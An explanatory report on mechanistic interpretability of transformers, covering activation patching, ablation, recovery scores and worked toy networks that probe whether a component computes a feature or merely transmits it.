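# Computing a feature or transmitting it: what interventions on transformer components can show

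## The residual stream and the interventions made on it

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Nearly all current language models are transformers. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain their outputs by working out what their activations (the numbers a model computes between input and output) represent and how each set produces the next. Its main experimental tool is the intervention, in which a researcher overwrites an activation while the model runs and checks whether the answer changes.

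When overwriting a part changes the answer, that part may have computed the signal that determined the answer, or it may have transmitted a signal that an earlier part computed. Telling these apart requires knowing how the parts of a transformer connect and what each kind of intervention replaces.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses a pair of prompts that illustrates most of this. A model should complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".

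### One layer, written out

The model has a vector of hundreds or thousands of entries for each token position. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector that represents the token, and each layer adds to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. The name and this description come from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, and most later work uses both.

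A standard layer $\ell$ updates the stream in two steps. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, they are

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it arrives from the layer below, at all positions at once, $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$ is the layer's attention block and $\mathrm{MLP}_\ell$ its multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network. Substituting each layer's equation into the next gives

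$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right),$$

so the stream at any layer is the embeddings $h_0$ plus everything that the attention blocks and MLPs have added so far. An attention block in turn consists of several heads that work in parallel and whose outputs add up. "Component" will mean any part that takes its input from the stream and adds its output back: an attention head, an MLP layer, or a single neuron in an MLP.

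A component reads from the stream by multiplying it by a learned matrix, which picks out some directions and ignores others, and writes to it by adding a vector. A vector that layer 3 writes is therefore still a term in the sum at layer 30, and every component in between can in principle read it. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) uses this to draw connections between layers that are far apart. There is no delete operation, so layer 20 can overwrite layer 3's vector only by adding something close to its negative.

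The equation leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before it enters a component. Barez and colleagues justify the omission by noting that for a fixed input the operation is close to an affine map with a single scaling factor. An intervention changes that input, though, so a large one can also rescale contributions that the researcher did not alter. The equation also does not hold as written for models with hyper-connections, a newer design that keeps several parallel streams instead of one and is the subject of *Ablate and Rescue* (2026).

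The two kinds of block differ in what they can reach. At position $i$, an attention head writes

$$\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV},$$

in the form given by Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The $x_j$ are the stream vectors at position $i$ and the positions before it, $W_{OV}$ is a fixed learned matrix, and the attention weights $a_{ij}$, which add up to one, depend on how well a query from position $i$ matches a key from position $j$. A head therefore fetches material from other positions. An MLP writes $g(x_i W_{\text{in}})W_{\text{out}}$, where $g$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately, and only $x_i$ appears in it. It can transform what is at its own position and nothing else.

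In the Eiffel Tower prompt, the landmark's identity enters the model at the tokens of "Eiffel Tower", but the model predicts the next token from the last position, at "in". At least one attention head therefore has to carry information to that position. The architecture doesn't determine whether this information is closer to "this is about the Eiffel Tower" or already amounts to "Paris".

The model multiplies the final stream vector at the last position by an unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The multiplication is linear, so each logit is a sum with one contribution from each component, again setting normalisation aside.

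In this report, a feature is a variable that the model represents in its activations, such as "the landmark is in Paris". Ferrando and colleagues note that the term has no generally agreed definition. Barez and colleagues define it more strictly than most, as a geometric structure in activation space, often a direction, that both predicts a concept and causally influences it. A site is the place where an intervention acts, such as the output of one head or the whole residual stream at one layer and one position.

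### Replacing an activation

Every intervention discussed below replaces the value the model produced at a site with another value, then runs the rest of the model. The methods differ in where the replacement value comes from.

Ablation replaces the activation at a site to test what the model loses without it. Zero ablation replaces it with a vector of zeros. Mean ablation uses the site's average activation over a set of inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider this slightly more principled than zero ablation, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. Resample ablation uses the site's activation on another input. Zeros in particular can push a model into a state that no real input would produce, so a wrong answer may reflect general damage more than the loss of anything specific.

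In activation patching, the researcher chooses the other input deliberately. The method needs a clean prompt, whose answer the researcher wants to trace, and a corrupted prompt that differs from it in one key respect. Here "The Eiffel Tower is in" is the clean prompt and "The Colosseum is in" is the corrupted one. The procedure takes three runs. The first uses the clean prompt and saves the activations. The second uses the corrupted prompt and serves as a comparison. The third uses the corrupted prompt again, but replaces the activation at the chosen site with the saved clean one. The first run is called the donor run and the third is called the receiver run. If the model now completes the Colosseum prompt with "Paris", the patch has restored the clean behaviour.

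The swap can also run in the other direction, with the Colosseum run as donor and the Eiffel Tower run as receiver, to test whether the model still answers "Paris". This is resample ablation with a carefully chosen donor. Heimersheim and Nanda call the two directions denoising and noising, and stress that they are not symmetric. Denoising patches clean activations into the corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising patches corrupted activations into the clean run to test whether the clean ones are necessary to maintain it. Suppose a component C responds only when A and B both supply their signal. Restoring A alone does nothing, because B is still corrupted, but breaking A alone is enough to break C. If C needs only one of the two signals, restoring A is enough, and breaking A does nothing because B still supplies its signal. A researcher who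 patches in only one direction will miss A and B in one of these two arrangements.

Patching traces only the differences between two prompts, so the choice of prompts determines what it can find. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" as a donor prompt to find where the model represents the language, and "The Louvre is in" to find where it processes the landmark. The second comparison will not reveal parts of the model that represent only that the prompt is an English sentence about a location, even if the answer depends heavily on them. The results also depend on how the prompt is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda tested two methods, replacing a key token and adding random noise to its embedding, on a task where GPT-2 small has to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". The two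 methods identified different sets of attention heads as important.

A patch need not replace the whole activation. Subspace patching swaps only chosen directions. For a single direction, given by a unit vector $u$, the receiver's activation $h$ becomes

$$\tilde h = h - (h\cdot u)\,u + (h^{\text{donor}}\cdot u)\,u,$$

which removes the receiver's component along $u$ and puts the donor's there instead. If the model encodes "the landmark is in Paris" along $u$, this changes that feature and leaves everything at right angles to it alone.

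An interchange intervention is mechanically the same as activation patching, and many authors treat the terms as synonyms. It is useful to reserve "interchange intervention" for cases where a hypothesised algorithm predicts the effect of the swap. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes a task with two pairs of shapes, where the correct output is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm has one intermediate variable per pair, recording whether it matches. Suppose only the first pair matches in the receiver input and only the second in the donor input, so the answer to both is "false". If a group of neurons holds the first variable, moving its activations from donor to receiver leaves the receiver with two non-matching pairs, and the output should flip to "true". Geiger and colleagues score a hypothesis by the share of such swaps in which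 the network's and algorithm's outputs agree, which is a much stricter test than whether the output changed.

### Scoring the result

Patches rarely flip an answer cleanly, so researchers need a scale. The usual one starts from the logit difference, $\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Paris}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{Rome})$, and divides the change that the patch brings about by the whole gap between the clean and the corrupted run:

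$$R = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

Suppose the clean run gives Paris a logit of 16 and Rome 12, so $\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} = 4$, and the corrupted run gives them 12 and 14, so $\mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}} = -2$. If the logits after the patch are 15 and 12.5, their difference is 2.5 and the recovery score is $(2.5+2)/(4+2) = 0.75$. A score of 0 means the patch left the logit difference unchanged, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean value. The score can also fall outside this range. For example, a patched difference of 5.2 would give a score of 1.2.

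For patches in the other direction, some authors reverse the scale. In *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (models that score how good a response is), 1.0 means that the patch has completely removed the original preference. A high score may therefore mean either restoration or destruction, and one has to check which.

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to the probability of "Paris" because components add to logits, while their effect on a probability depends on its starting value. Adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty. The difference also cancels out the effect of components that favour both cities equally, such as those that promote city names in general. But it can mislead. With the invented numbers, a patch that only damages the model, leaving Paris and Rome both with a logit of 10, gives a difference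 of 0 and thus a recovery of $2/6$, or 0.33, even though the model has no preference for Paris. Checking the two logits separately reveals this problem.

### Direct and indirect effect

When a patch replaces a component's output and all later components recalculate theirs, the resulting change in the answer is the component's total effect. The part that reaches the logits straight through the stream is the direct effect. The indirect effect is the rest, which arises because later components read the altered stream and write something different themselves.

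Since the stream is a sum, the split is exact as long as normalisation stays fixed. Let $w$ be the unembedding vector for "Paris" minus the one for "Rome", let $\Delta_c$ be the change in what the patched component writes at the last position, and let $\Delta_k$ be the change this causes in what a later component $k$ writes there. Then

$$\Delta\mathrm{LD} = \underbrace{\Delta_c\cdot w}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\sum_{k\ \text{after}\ c}\Delta_k\cdot w}_{\text{indirect}}.$$

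The patch in the example raised the logit difference by 4.5. If the component's own output accounts for 1.0 of that, later components supplied the other 3.5. A component that writes only at the position of "Tower" has no direct effect on this prediction, because the logits at "in" depend on the stream at "in". It can affect the prediction only through later attention heads. Path patching can measure such routes separately by changing what one component receives from another while holding the remaining routes fixed.

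Papers use the term "indirect effect" differently. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) uses it for the change in output when one sets an intermediate part of the model to a different value. Ferrando and colleagues call this a component's total effect. The terms differ because Mueller and colleagues define the effect relative to the input, so anything that passes through an intermediate component is indirect, including what that component then sends straight to the logits.

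### From effect to role

Suppose the score of 0.75 belongs to the output of the MLP in layer 20 at the position of "in". For Zhang and Nanda, such a result suggests that the component is important for producing the answer. Authors often go further and take the effect to show where the computation happens. For example, *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a recovery of 1.000 from patching after the attention block of layer 1, and concludes that patching "localizes the computation to layer-1 attention", though it has other evidence as well, including a test that cuts attention connections. The general inference is that a component performs the computation if intervening on it changes the answer.

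The score measures only what happens after the vector is patched in, so it doesn't show where the information in the vector came from. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, an activation from a clean run already depends on the clean outputs of every earlier layer, so the vector from layer 20 carries whatever those layers computed from "Eiffel Tower". This MLP may have been the first component to compute "Paris", or "Paris" may have been in the stream several layers earlier and the MLP only copied it into a direction that the unembedding matrix reads.

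## What it means to compute a feature and what it means to transmit one

Whether the MLP in layer 20 computed "Paris" depends partly on what counts as computing. We could say a component computes a feature if it adds information about the feature, if it makes the feature usable when it wasn't before, or if its own parameters hold the mapping from inputs to the feature. No component of any transformer meets the information definition. The usability and weights definitions agree on easy cases but disagree on some harder ones.

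### Adding information

Mutual information measures how far knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(T;X) = H(T) - H(T\mid X),$$

where $H(T)$ is the entropy of $T$ in bits and $H(T\mid X)$ is the entropy that remains once $X$ is known. Suppose a model receives prompts such as "6 + 8 =", with each digit equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, and let $T$ be the sum. Its entropy is about 4.03 bits. The prompt $S$ settles the sum completely, so $H(T\mid S)=0$ and the prompt already carries all 4.03 bits before the model has done anything.

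According to the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, applying a function to a variable cannot increase its information about anything else. With fixed weights, the stream at each layer (all positions taken together) is a function of the stream at the layer below, and the embeddings are a function of the prompt. Therefore

$$I(T;S)\;\ge\; I(T;h_0)\;\ge\; I(T;h_1)\;\ge\;\dots\;\ge\; I(T;h_L),$$

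where $L$ is the number of layers. The layer that works out "14" adds nothing on this measure.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) made this argument about BERT, an early transformer language model, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They added that if no two sentences share a representation, the inequality becomes an equality, and BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself. They supported that condition informally, arguing that there are only countably many sentences and that BERT maps them into a continuous space.

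Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a version of it for models that predict the next token. If a model starts from random weights and is trained for any finite number of gradient steps, then with probability one any two different prompts give different final states at the last position. The proof treats the distance between the two states as a function of the weights. That function is real-analytic (very smooth), so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, and one example of weights that separate the two prompts shows that it isn't zero everywhere. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts that gave the same state. The theorem assumes smooth activation functions and exact arithmetic, and rounding can make different prompts give the same state. Under those assumptions,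 information about the sum stays constant from the first layer to the last.

Restricting the definition to a single position does not fix it. The stream at "=" starts with no information about the digits and ends with all of it, but only attention can add that information, since an MLP reads nothing outside its own position. Under this definition, the heads that fetch the digits would compute the sum and an MLP that adds them never would, which is close to the opposite of what people mean by "compute".

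### Making a feature usable

An encrypted message contains the same information as its plain text, but it is no use to someone who can't decrypt it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, built a measure around this example. They fix a class $\mathcal V$ of predictors that a reader may use, and define

$$H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\,\mathbb E\big[-\log f[X](T)\big],\qquad I_{\mathcal V}(X\to T)=H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid X).$$

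The first quantity is the average loss of the best predictor in the class. The second is how much that loss falls when the predictors are given $X$ instead of nothing. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor, $I_{\mathcal V}$ is ordinary mutual information. If it contains only linear predictors of a certain kind, $I_{\mathcal V}$ is the variance explained by a linear regression.

Computation can increase usable information. As *Data Checklist* (2024) points out, processing does this by making existing information easier to use, without creating any new information. The data-processing inequality therefore still holds, and Xu and colleagues overstate the effect when they describe it as a violation.

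The shape-matching task of Geiger and colleagues gives a case small enough to calculate. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be 1 or 0 according to whether each pair of shapes matches, with all four combinations equally likely, and let the feature be whether $p_1$ and $p_2$ agree. A linear reader (here, logistic regression on $p_1$ and $p_2$) can do no better than a coin toss, because any weight on $p_1$ helps as often as it hurts, and likewise for $p_2$. So $I_{\mathcal V}=0$. Now let an MLP with two neurons write

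$$|p_1-p_2| = \mathrm{ReLU}(p_1-p_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(p_2-p_1)$$

into the stream, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A linear reader of that output can tell agreement from disagreement every time, and $I_{\mathcal V}$ is 1 bit. Mutual information was 1 bit all along. If anything counts as computing a feature, this does.

Linear readers are the usual choice because components read the stream through matrices, so a later component can extract a linearly readable feature in its first step. But an MLP then applies a nonlinearity, so it can also use features that no linear reader could extract.

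The limits of readers also matter in practice. Pimentel and colleagues trained probes (small models that predict a property from activations) to identify parts of speech from BERT's vectors and from those of fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. BERT's vectors determine the word, so they contain at least as much information about its part of speech as fastText's do, yet the estimated information was higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the field needed a rigorous account of "ease of extraction", and named the framework of Xu and colleagues as possibly the only attempt at one. *Activation Transport Operators* (2025) applies a related idea to transformers by testing whether a linear map from earlier activations predicts a later feature.

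### Holding the mapping in the weights

The weights definition is based on what training put into a component. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) illustrates it with the prompt "Michael Jordan plays". An attention head moves a "Michael" feature to the position of "Jordan". The MLP there combines the two names into a single "Michael Jordan" feature, and its weights connect that feature to "basketball". This is a sketch of how recall could work, not a measurement of a particular model. In the sketch, the MLP's weights contain the fact that Michael Jordan plays basketball, while the head would move any first name in the same way and its weights contain nothing about basketball.

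Every component holds some mapping in its weights, even one that only copies, so the definition has to exclude mappings from a feature to itself. That requires deciding which re-encodings still count as the same feature. The definition also has to say where the mapping starts. The MLP in the illustration maps "Michael Jordan" to "basketball", but it doesn't map the letters of the prompt to "basketball" by itself, because the embedding and the head do part of that work. For the definition to apply to a single component, the mapping has to start from the component's own input. Weight Patching, which intervenes on parameters instead of activations, is one attempt to test for such a mapping.

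### Copies, sums and other hard cases

Suppose a head always attends to the previous token and copies a feature from there unchanged. Its weights contain only the identity map, and the feature was readable before the head acted, so the head is a transmitter on both definitions. This assumes that "before" covers every upstream position. If we checked only the position where the copy arrives, the feature would be newly readable there, and the head would count as having computed it.

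A component that multiplies a feature by three also transmits it, unless the reader can only use weights below a certain size. Rotation is similar. Rosario Freytes (2026), in *Architecture Before the Formula*, replaces two numbers $(u,v)$ with $(u+v,\,u-v)$. No information is lost, and a linear reader can recover $u$ as half the sum of the new numbers. But a reader with access to only one of the numbers could get $u$ only before the change.

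The choice of reader matters for the layer-20 MLP. The unembedding matrix computes each token's score along a fixed direction for that token. Suppose "Paris" was already in the stream at right angles to its direction, and the MLP re-encoded it along that direction. The unembedding could then use it for the first time, although an arbitrary linear reader could have found it earlier. In that case, the MLP computed "Paris" relative to the unembedding but transmitted it relative to the arbitrary linear reader.

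Even among linear classifiers, whether a component counts as computing a feature can depend on which classifier reads the stream. Suppose the stream represents the sum of two digits as a single number $s$ along one direction, and an MLP converts it into 19 separate directions, one for each possible sum from 0 to 18. Before the conversion, a yes-or-no linear classifier can't detect whether the sum is 14, because a single threshold can't separate 14 from both 13 and 15. A linear classifier that scores all 19 sums at once can, because it can give sum $k$ the score $ks-k^2/2$, which is highest at $k=s$. The MLP therefore computed "the sum is 14" relative to the yes-or-no classifier, but only re-encoded it relative to the 19-way classifier.

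Addition is also hard to classify. If two digits lie along separate directions at the same position, a linear reader can already read their sum by weighting both directions equally. A component that writes the sum therefore computes nothing under the usability definition, but it does compute under the weights definition because its matrix maps two features to a third. If the digits are at different positions, a linear reader restricted to one position can read only one of them. A head that attends equally to both positions and writes the average of the digits makes their sum readable at a single position for the first time, and it counts as computing under either definition.

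A transformer can add two digits without any single component that adds them. If one head copies the first digit into a direction and another head copies the second digit into the same direction, the residual stream adds them up. Each head alone is a relay, meaning a component that transmits a feature to another position, layer or direction, but the two heads together compute the sum.

Features that emerge gradually cause a different problem. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, tracked how well the stream separates seven concepts, including sentiment, negation and certainty, across the layers of 35 models. Separation developed over stretches of layers and often had more than one peak. This is a preprint by an independent researcher, who retracted claims from the first version in the second. Its measure also follows the stream as a whole, so it can't show whether attention or MLPs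 caused a rise. But gradual build-up is plausible, and it makes a threshold for readability misleading. Suppose a linear reader's accuracy climbs from 50% to 98% over twelve layers, four points at a time. If 90% counts as readable, only the tenth layer computes the feature, although all twelve contributed equally. It is better to say that the twelve layers compute the feature as a unit.

The last case is recomputation. Suppose an early MLP has already written "Paris", and the MLP in layer 20 derives "Paris" again from the features of "Eiffel Tower". The later MLP's weights hold the mapping, so it computes "Paris" under the weights definition. Under the usability definition it doesn't, if the test is whether "Paris" was readable anywhere upstream. That seems wrong, since removing the earlier "Paris" would not change what the later MLP writes. The test should cover only the features the component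 uses. Reading the stream is not enough to identify them, because a component may not use a feature that is present.

### Fetching by pointer

A head both computes and transmits when it chooses where to copy from. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found a case in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. They gave the model short stories and asked what a character believes a container holds. A story might have Bob fill one container with beer and Carla fill another with coffee, with neither seeing what the other does. The model answered 95.7% of the questions correctly, and the experiments used only questions it got right.

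They call the mechanism a lookback. While reading the story, the model marks each character, object and drink with an ordering ID, a feature that records whether it came first or second among its kind. The model copies the IDs of the character and the object to the position of the corresponding drink, where they serve as an address. When the question mentions Carla and her container, the model copies their IDs to the final position, where they serve as a pointer. The pointer matches the address because both are copies of the same IDs, so attention at the final position finds the right drink and fetches its ordering ID, "second". In a further lookback, attention uses this ID as a pointer to find the second drink and fetch the word "coffee".

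The evidence comes from interchange interventions on the residual stream at the final position. The donor story lists the characters and objects in the opposite order and uses new drinks, so its correct answer is, for example, "tea". Patching after layer 56 changes the receiver's answer from "coffee" to "tea", which means the stream at that position contains the word itself by then. Patching between layers 34 and 52 instead changes the answer to "beer", the first drink in the receiver's story, which neither run gives on its own. Patching in those layers transfers a pointer to the first drink, and the receiver run uses it to retrieve the drink from its own story. Both effects occurred in almost all of the 80 samples. The pointer fits into a subspace of 20 dimensions and the word into one of 33, out of 8,192.

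The heads that fetched "coffee" transmitted one feature and computed another. They transmitted the word, which was readable at its own position from the embedding onwards. They computed the feature "the answer is coffee", which no position held before the fetch. A linear reader could not have obtained this feature even if given the pointer and both drinks. If the order of the drinks and the pointer are random, such a reader can narrow the answer down to beer or coffee, which leaves exactly one bit missing. The fetch supplies that bit because attention weights depend on the product of a query and a key, and a linear reader can't multiply its inputs together. Asking for a component's role therefore makes sense only if we name the feature.

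Moving information is also part of the algorithm here, because without the copies of the ordering IDs the model would have nothing to match and could not select a drink. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) uses this kind of result to separate the roles by whether the model combines transplanted content with the receiver's own data or only passes on the donor's answer.

In the same study, the model appears to use another lookback when the story says that one character can watch the other. Prakash and colleagues could not establish what this lookback fetches, but they suspect it is the ordering ID of the character being watched. Until someone identifies the feature, we cannot use either definition to classify the heads that fetch it.

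### Whether a state has a role of its own

In the lookback mechanism, the model first fetches the ordering ID "second" and then uses it as a pointer to fetch something else. The information stays the same and only its use changes. Rosario Freytes generalises this into deep learning externalism, the view that an operation's role depends on what produces its input and what reads its output.

If we cut a network at an intermediate state, everything before the cut is the producer of that state and everything after it is the receiver. In a chain of three operations, the middle one belongs to the receiver if the cut comes before it and to the producer if the cut comes after it, even though the network is the same.

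A theorem then shows that the choice of producer can affect what a receiver can recover, even when the producer loses no information. In an example with two numbers, $u$ and $v$, and two token positions, one producer puts both numbers at the first position, and the other puts $u$ at the first and $v$ at the second. One receiver can read only the first position, while the other can also attend to the second. Both receivers can distinguish exactly the same inputs after the first producer, but only the receiver with attention can recover $v$ after the second.

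The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't fully support the general claim. The framework defines roles as depending on producers and receivers, so the theorem isn't evidence that roles depend on them. The theorem also compares what whole families of possible receivers could distinguish, and doesn't establish what a particular trained component did or what an intervention on it would show.

The vector for "Paris" at some position could come from an MLP that mapped "Eiffel Tower" to "Paris", or from a head that copied "Paris" from an earlier sentence in the prompt. The vector could be identical in both cases, so we can't tell which happened by looking at it alone. "Computed" and "transmitted" therefore have to describe a component in relation to its inputs.

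The receiver seems less important to me than the framework makes it, at least for this distinction. The MLP that computed whether $p_1$ and $p_2$ agree has computed that feature even if no later component reads it. Later components determine whether the result affects the answer. The researcher sets the class of readers in the usability definition as a standard, and it doesn't have to match the readers that come next in the model.

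### Which verdicts depend on the definition

The usability definition, restricted to the inputs a component draws on, is the most useful one for interpreting interventions. A component computes a feature if a linear reader can read the feature from the component's output but not from any single position in those inputs. It transmits the feature if a linear reader could already read the feature at one of those positions and the component passes it on.

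| What the component does | Usability definition | Weights definition | What can change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies a feature to another position | transmits | transmits | looking only at the destination |
| Amplifies or rotates a feature | transmits | transmits | a more restricted reader |
| Turns one number into 19 directions | depends on the reader | computes, if this is a new feature | yes-or-no or 19-way reader |
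| Adds two features at one position | transmits | computes | choice of definition |
| Adds features from two positions | computes | computes | a reader that sees all positions |
| Adds one small step to a gradual build-up | contributes | contributes | taking all the layers as one unit |
| Derives again a feature that already exists | computes | computes | counting everything upstream as input |
| Selects a position and fetches its content | transmits the content, computes the answer | same | which feature one names |
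| Works out whether two features agree | computes | computes | a nonlinear reader |

Even in the last row, the verdict can depend on the unit of analysis. One of the two neurons in that MLP writes $\mathrm{ReLU}(p_1-p_2)$. Its output alone gives a linear reader only about 0.31 bits about whether the pairs agree, because it responds to only one of the two ways they can disagree. But $p_1$ and $p_2$ are still in the stream, and a linear reader that also has access to them can compute $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(p_1-p_2)-p_1+p_2$, which equals $|p_1-p_2|$, without the other neuron. Whether a single neuron computed the feature therefore depends on whether one examines its output or the stream after it has written.

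With linear readers, whole layers as units and all upstream positions counted, copying a feature is always transmission, while working out whether two features agree is always computation. Whether the MLP in layer 20 computed "Paris" then depends on what information it used. If "Paris" was already linearly readable upstream and the MLP passed it on, the MLP was a relay, even with a recovery score of 0.75.

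## Why an intervention at one site gives the same result for both

The layer-20 MLP's recovery score of 0.75 is consistent with the MLP either computing "Paris" or copying it, and a short proof shows why. The proof also shows the limits of this result. Some interventions can distinguish the two roles, although people sometimes conclude that none can.

### The proposition

Take a site, such as the output of one MLP at one position, and let $s(x)$ be the activation there on input $x$. Let $r(x)$ be everything else that later components use and that doesn't depend on the site. This includes the stream to which the MLP adds its output, and the streams at other positions. The rest of the network applies some function $D$ to the two, so the output is

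$$y = D(s(x),\, r(x)).$$

Every transformer fits this form, because information in a forward pass flows only from earlier layers to later ones. An intervention at the site replaces $s(x)$ with another value $s^*$, which can be zero, an average, the activation $s(x')$ from a donor input $x'$, or a mixture of $s(x)$ and $s(x')$.

> *Proposition.* Suppose two networks have the same $s$, $r$ and $D$ on a set of inputs. Then every intervention at the site with its receiver and donors from that set gives the same output in both networks, however each produces $s$.

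*Proof.* Let $x$ be the receiver input. The two networks have the same $s(x)$ and the same donor activations, so the intervention arrives at the same $s^*$ in both. It leaves $r(x)$ alone, because $r(x)$ doesn't depend on the site. Both networks therefore output $D(s^*, r(x))$. ∎

The proof uses only the values of $s$, not the process that produces them. In the theory of Geiger and colleagues, each variable has a mechanism, a function that sets its value from the values of other variables. A hard intervention replaces that function with a constant. Two models that differ only in the mechanism for $s$ therefore become identical when $s$ is set to the same constant in both.

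This argument needs few assumptions. $D$ can be arbitrarily nonlinear, so layer normalisation makes no difference. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which start doing a task when an intervention disrupts the heads that normally do it. These make no difference either if they are downstream of the site, because they are then part of $D$.

No two trained models will ever have the same $s$, $r$ and $D$, but the second network doesn't have to exist. The argument also applies to one network and two hypotheses about how it produces $s$, because both hypotheses predict the same result for every intervention at the site.

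### Two small networks

Let a network have two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1 and each with its own direction in the stream at a single position. The network should give some token a logit of 4 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. It has two MLPs. MLP 1 writes a number $u$, MLP 2 writes a number $v$, and the unembedding turns $v$ into a logit of $4v$. There are two ways to do it:

$$\text{Network 1:}\quad u=\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1),\qquad v=\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$$

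$$\text{Network 2:}\quad u=\mathrm{ReLU}(a)=a,\qquad v=\mathrm{ReLU}(u+b-1)$$

The networks give the same output on all four inputs because $a+b-1$ is positive only when both inputs are 1. In Network 1, MLP 1 computes whether both inputs are 1, and MLP 2 copies the result. In Network 2, MLP 1 copies $a$, and MLP 2 computes whether both inputs are 1.

That follows from the weights definition. The usability definition gives the same answer if the reader, like the unembedding, has to get the logit as a weighted sum. A weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ plus a constant that equals 0 on $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ is also 0 on $(1,1)$, so such a reader can't get "both inputs are 1" until an MLP writes it. The usability definition gives a different answer if the reader is a yes-or-no classifier, because the classifier can check whether $a+b$ is more than 1.5.

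The standard experiments are ablation and patching, with $(1,1)$ as the clean input and $(0,1)$ as the corrupted one. Ablation here means setting an activation to zero in the clean run, and patching means copying an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run. The table gives the logit before and after each intervention.

| | Where it computes "both are 1" | Ablate MLP 1 | Ablate MLP 2 | Patch MLP 1 | Patch MLP 2 |
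|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | MLP 1 | 4 → 0 | 4 → 0 | 0 → 4 | 0 → 4 |
| Network 2 | MLP 2 | 4 → 0 | 4 → 0 | 0 → 4 | 0 → 4 |

Both MLPs get a perfect score in both networks, and the two rows are identical apart from the column that no experiment supplied.

The experiments at MLP 2 had to give the same results for both networks. In each network, the output $v$ of MLP 2 is 1 on $(1,1)$ and 0 on the other three inputs, and the logit is $4v$, so the proposition applies to every possible input. Therefore, no intervention on the output of MLP 2 can show whether MLP 2 computed the feature or copied it.

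At MLP 1, the intervention gave the same result for both networks because of the choice of prompts. The networks share $s$ and $D$ only on inputs where $b=1$, and the clean and corrupted inputs both have $b=1$. On the input $(1,0)$, $u$ is 0 in Network 1 and 1 in Network 2, so the networks don't share $s$ there.

Patching MLP 1 distinguishes the two networks when the donor and receiver differ only in $b$, as with donor $(1,1)$ and receiver $(1,0)$. In Network 1, the patch carries the finished result, which MLP 2 copies, so the logit is 4. In Network 2, the patch carries $a=1$, which the receiver already had. MLP 2 still reads $b=0$, so the logit stays at 0.

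This patch distinguishes the networks because MLP 2 is part of $D$ when the site is MLP 1. We can learn what a component does with its input by intervening on that input, but not by intervening on the component's output. The choice of replacement value also matters, because zero ablation of MLP 1 gives a logit of 0 on all four inputs in both networks and so can't distinguish them.

### What varying the other input can show

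A logit of 0 after the last patch doesn't prove that MLP 1 only copied $a$. Consider a third network, which checks $b$ twice:

$$\text{Network 3:}\quad u=\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1),\qquad v=\mathrm{ReLU}(u+b-1)$$

It gives the right output on all four inputs, and its MLP 1 computes "both inputs are 1" exactly as in Network 1. But MLP 2 looks at $b$ again, so patching MLP 1 from $(1,1)$ into $(1,0)$ gives 0, as in Network 2. A different pair of inputs is needed to separate those two. These are the logits after patching MLP 1:

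| Donor | Receiver | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$ | $(0,1)$ | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| $(1,1)$ | $(1,0)$ | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| $(1,0)$ | $(0,1)$ | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The 4 in the last row is the most informative entry. Neither $(1,0)$ nor $(0,1)$ gives a logit of 4 when the network runs normally. Network 2 gives it here because MLP 2 combines $a=1$ from the donor with $b=1$ from the receiver. Similarly, the answer "beer" in the belief-tracking experiments of Prakash and colleagues belonged to neither run. Such an answer is good evidence that the network combines the inputs downstream of the site.

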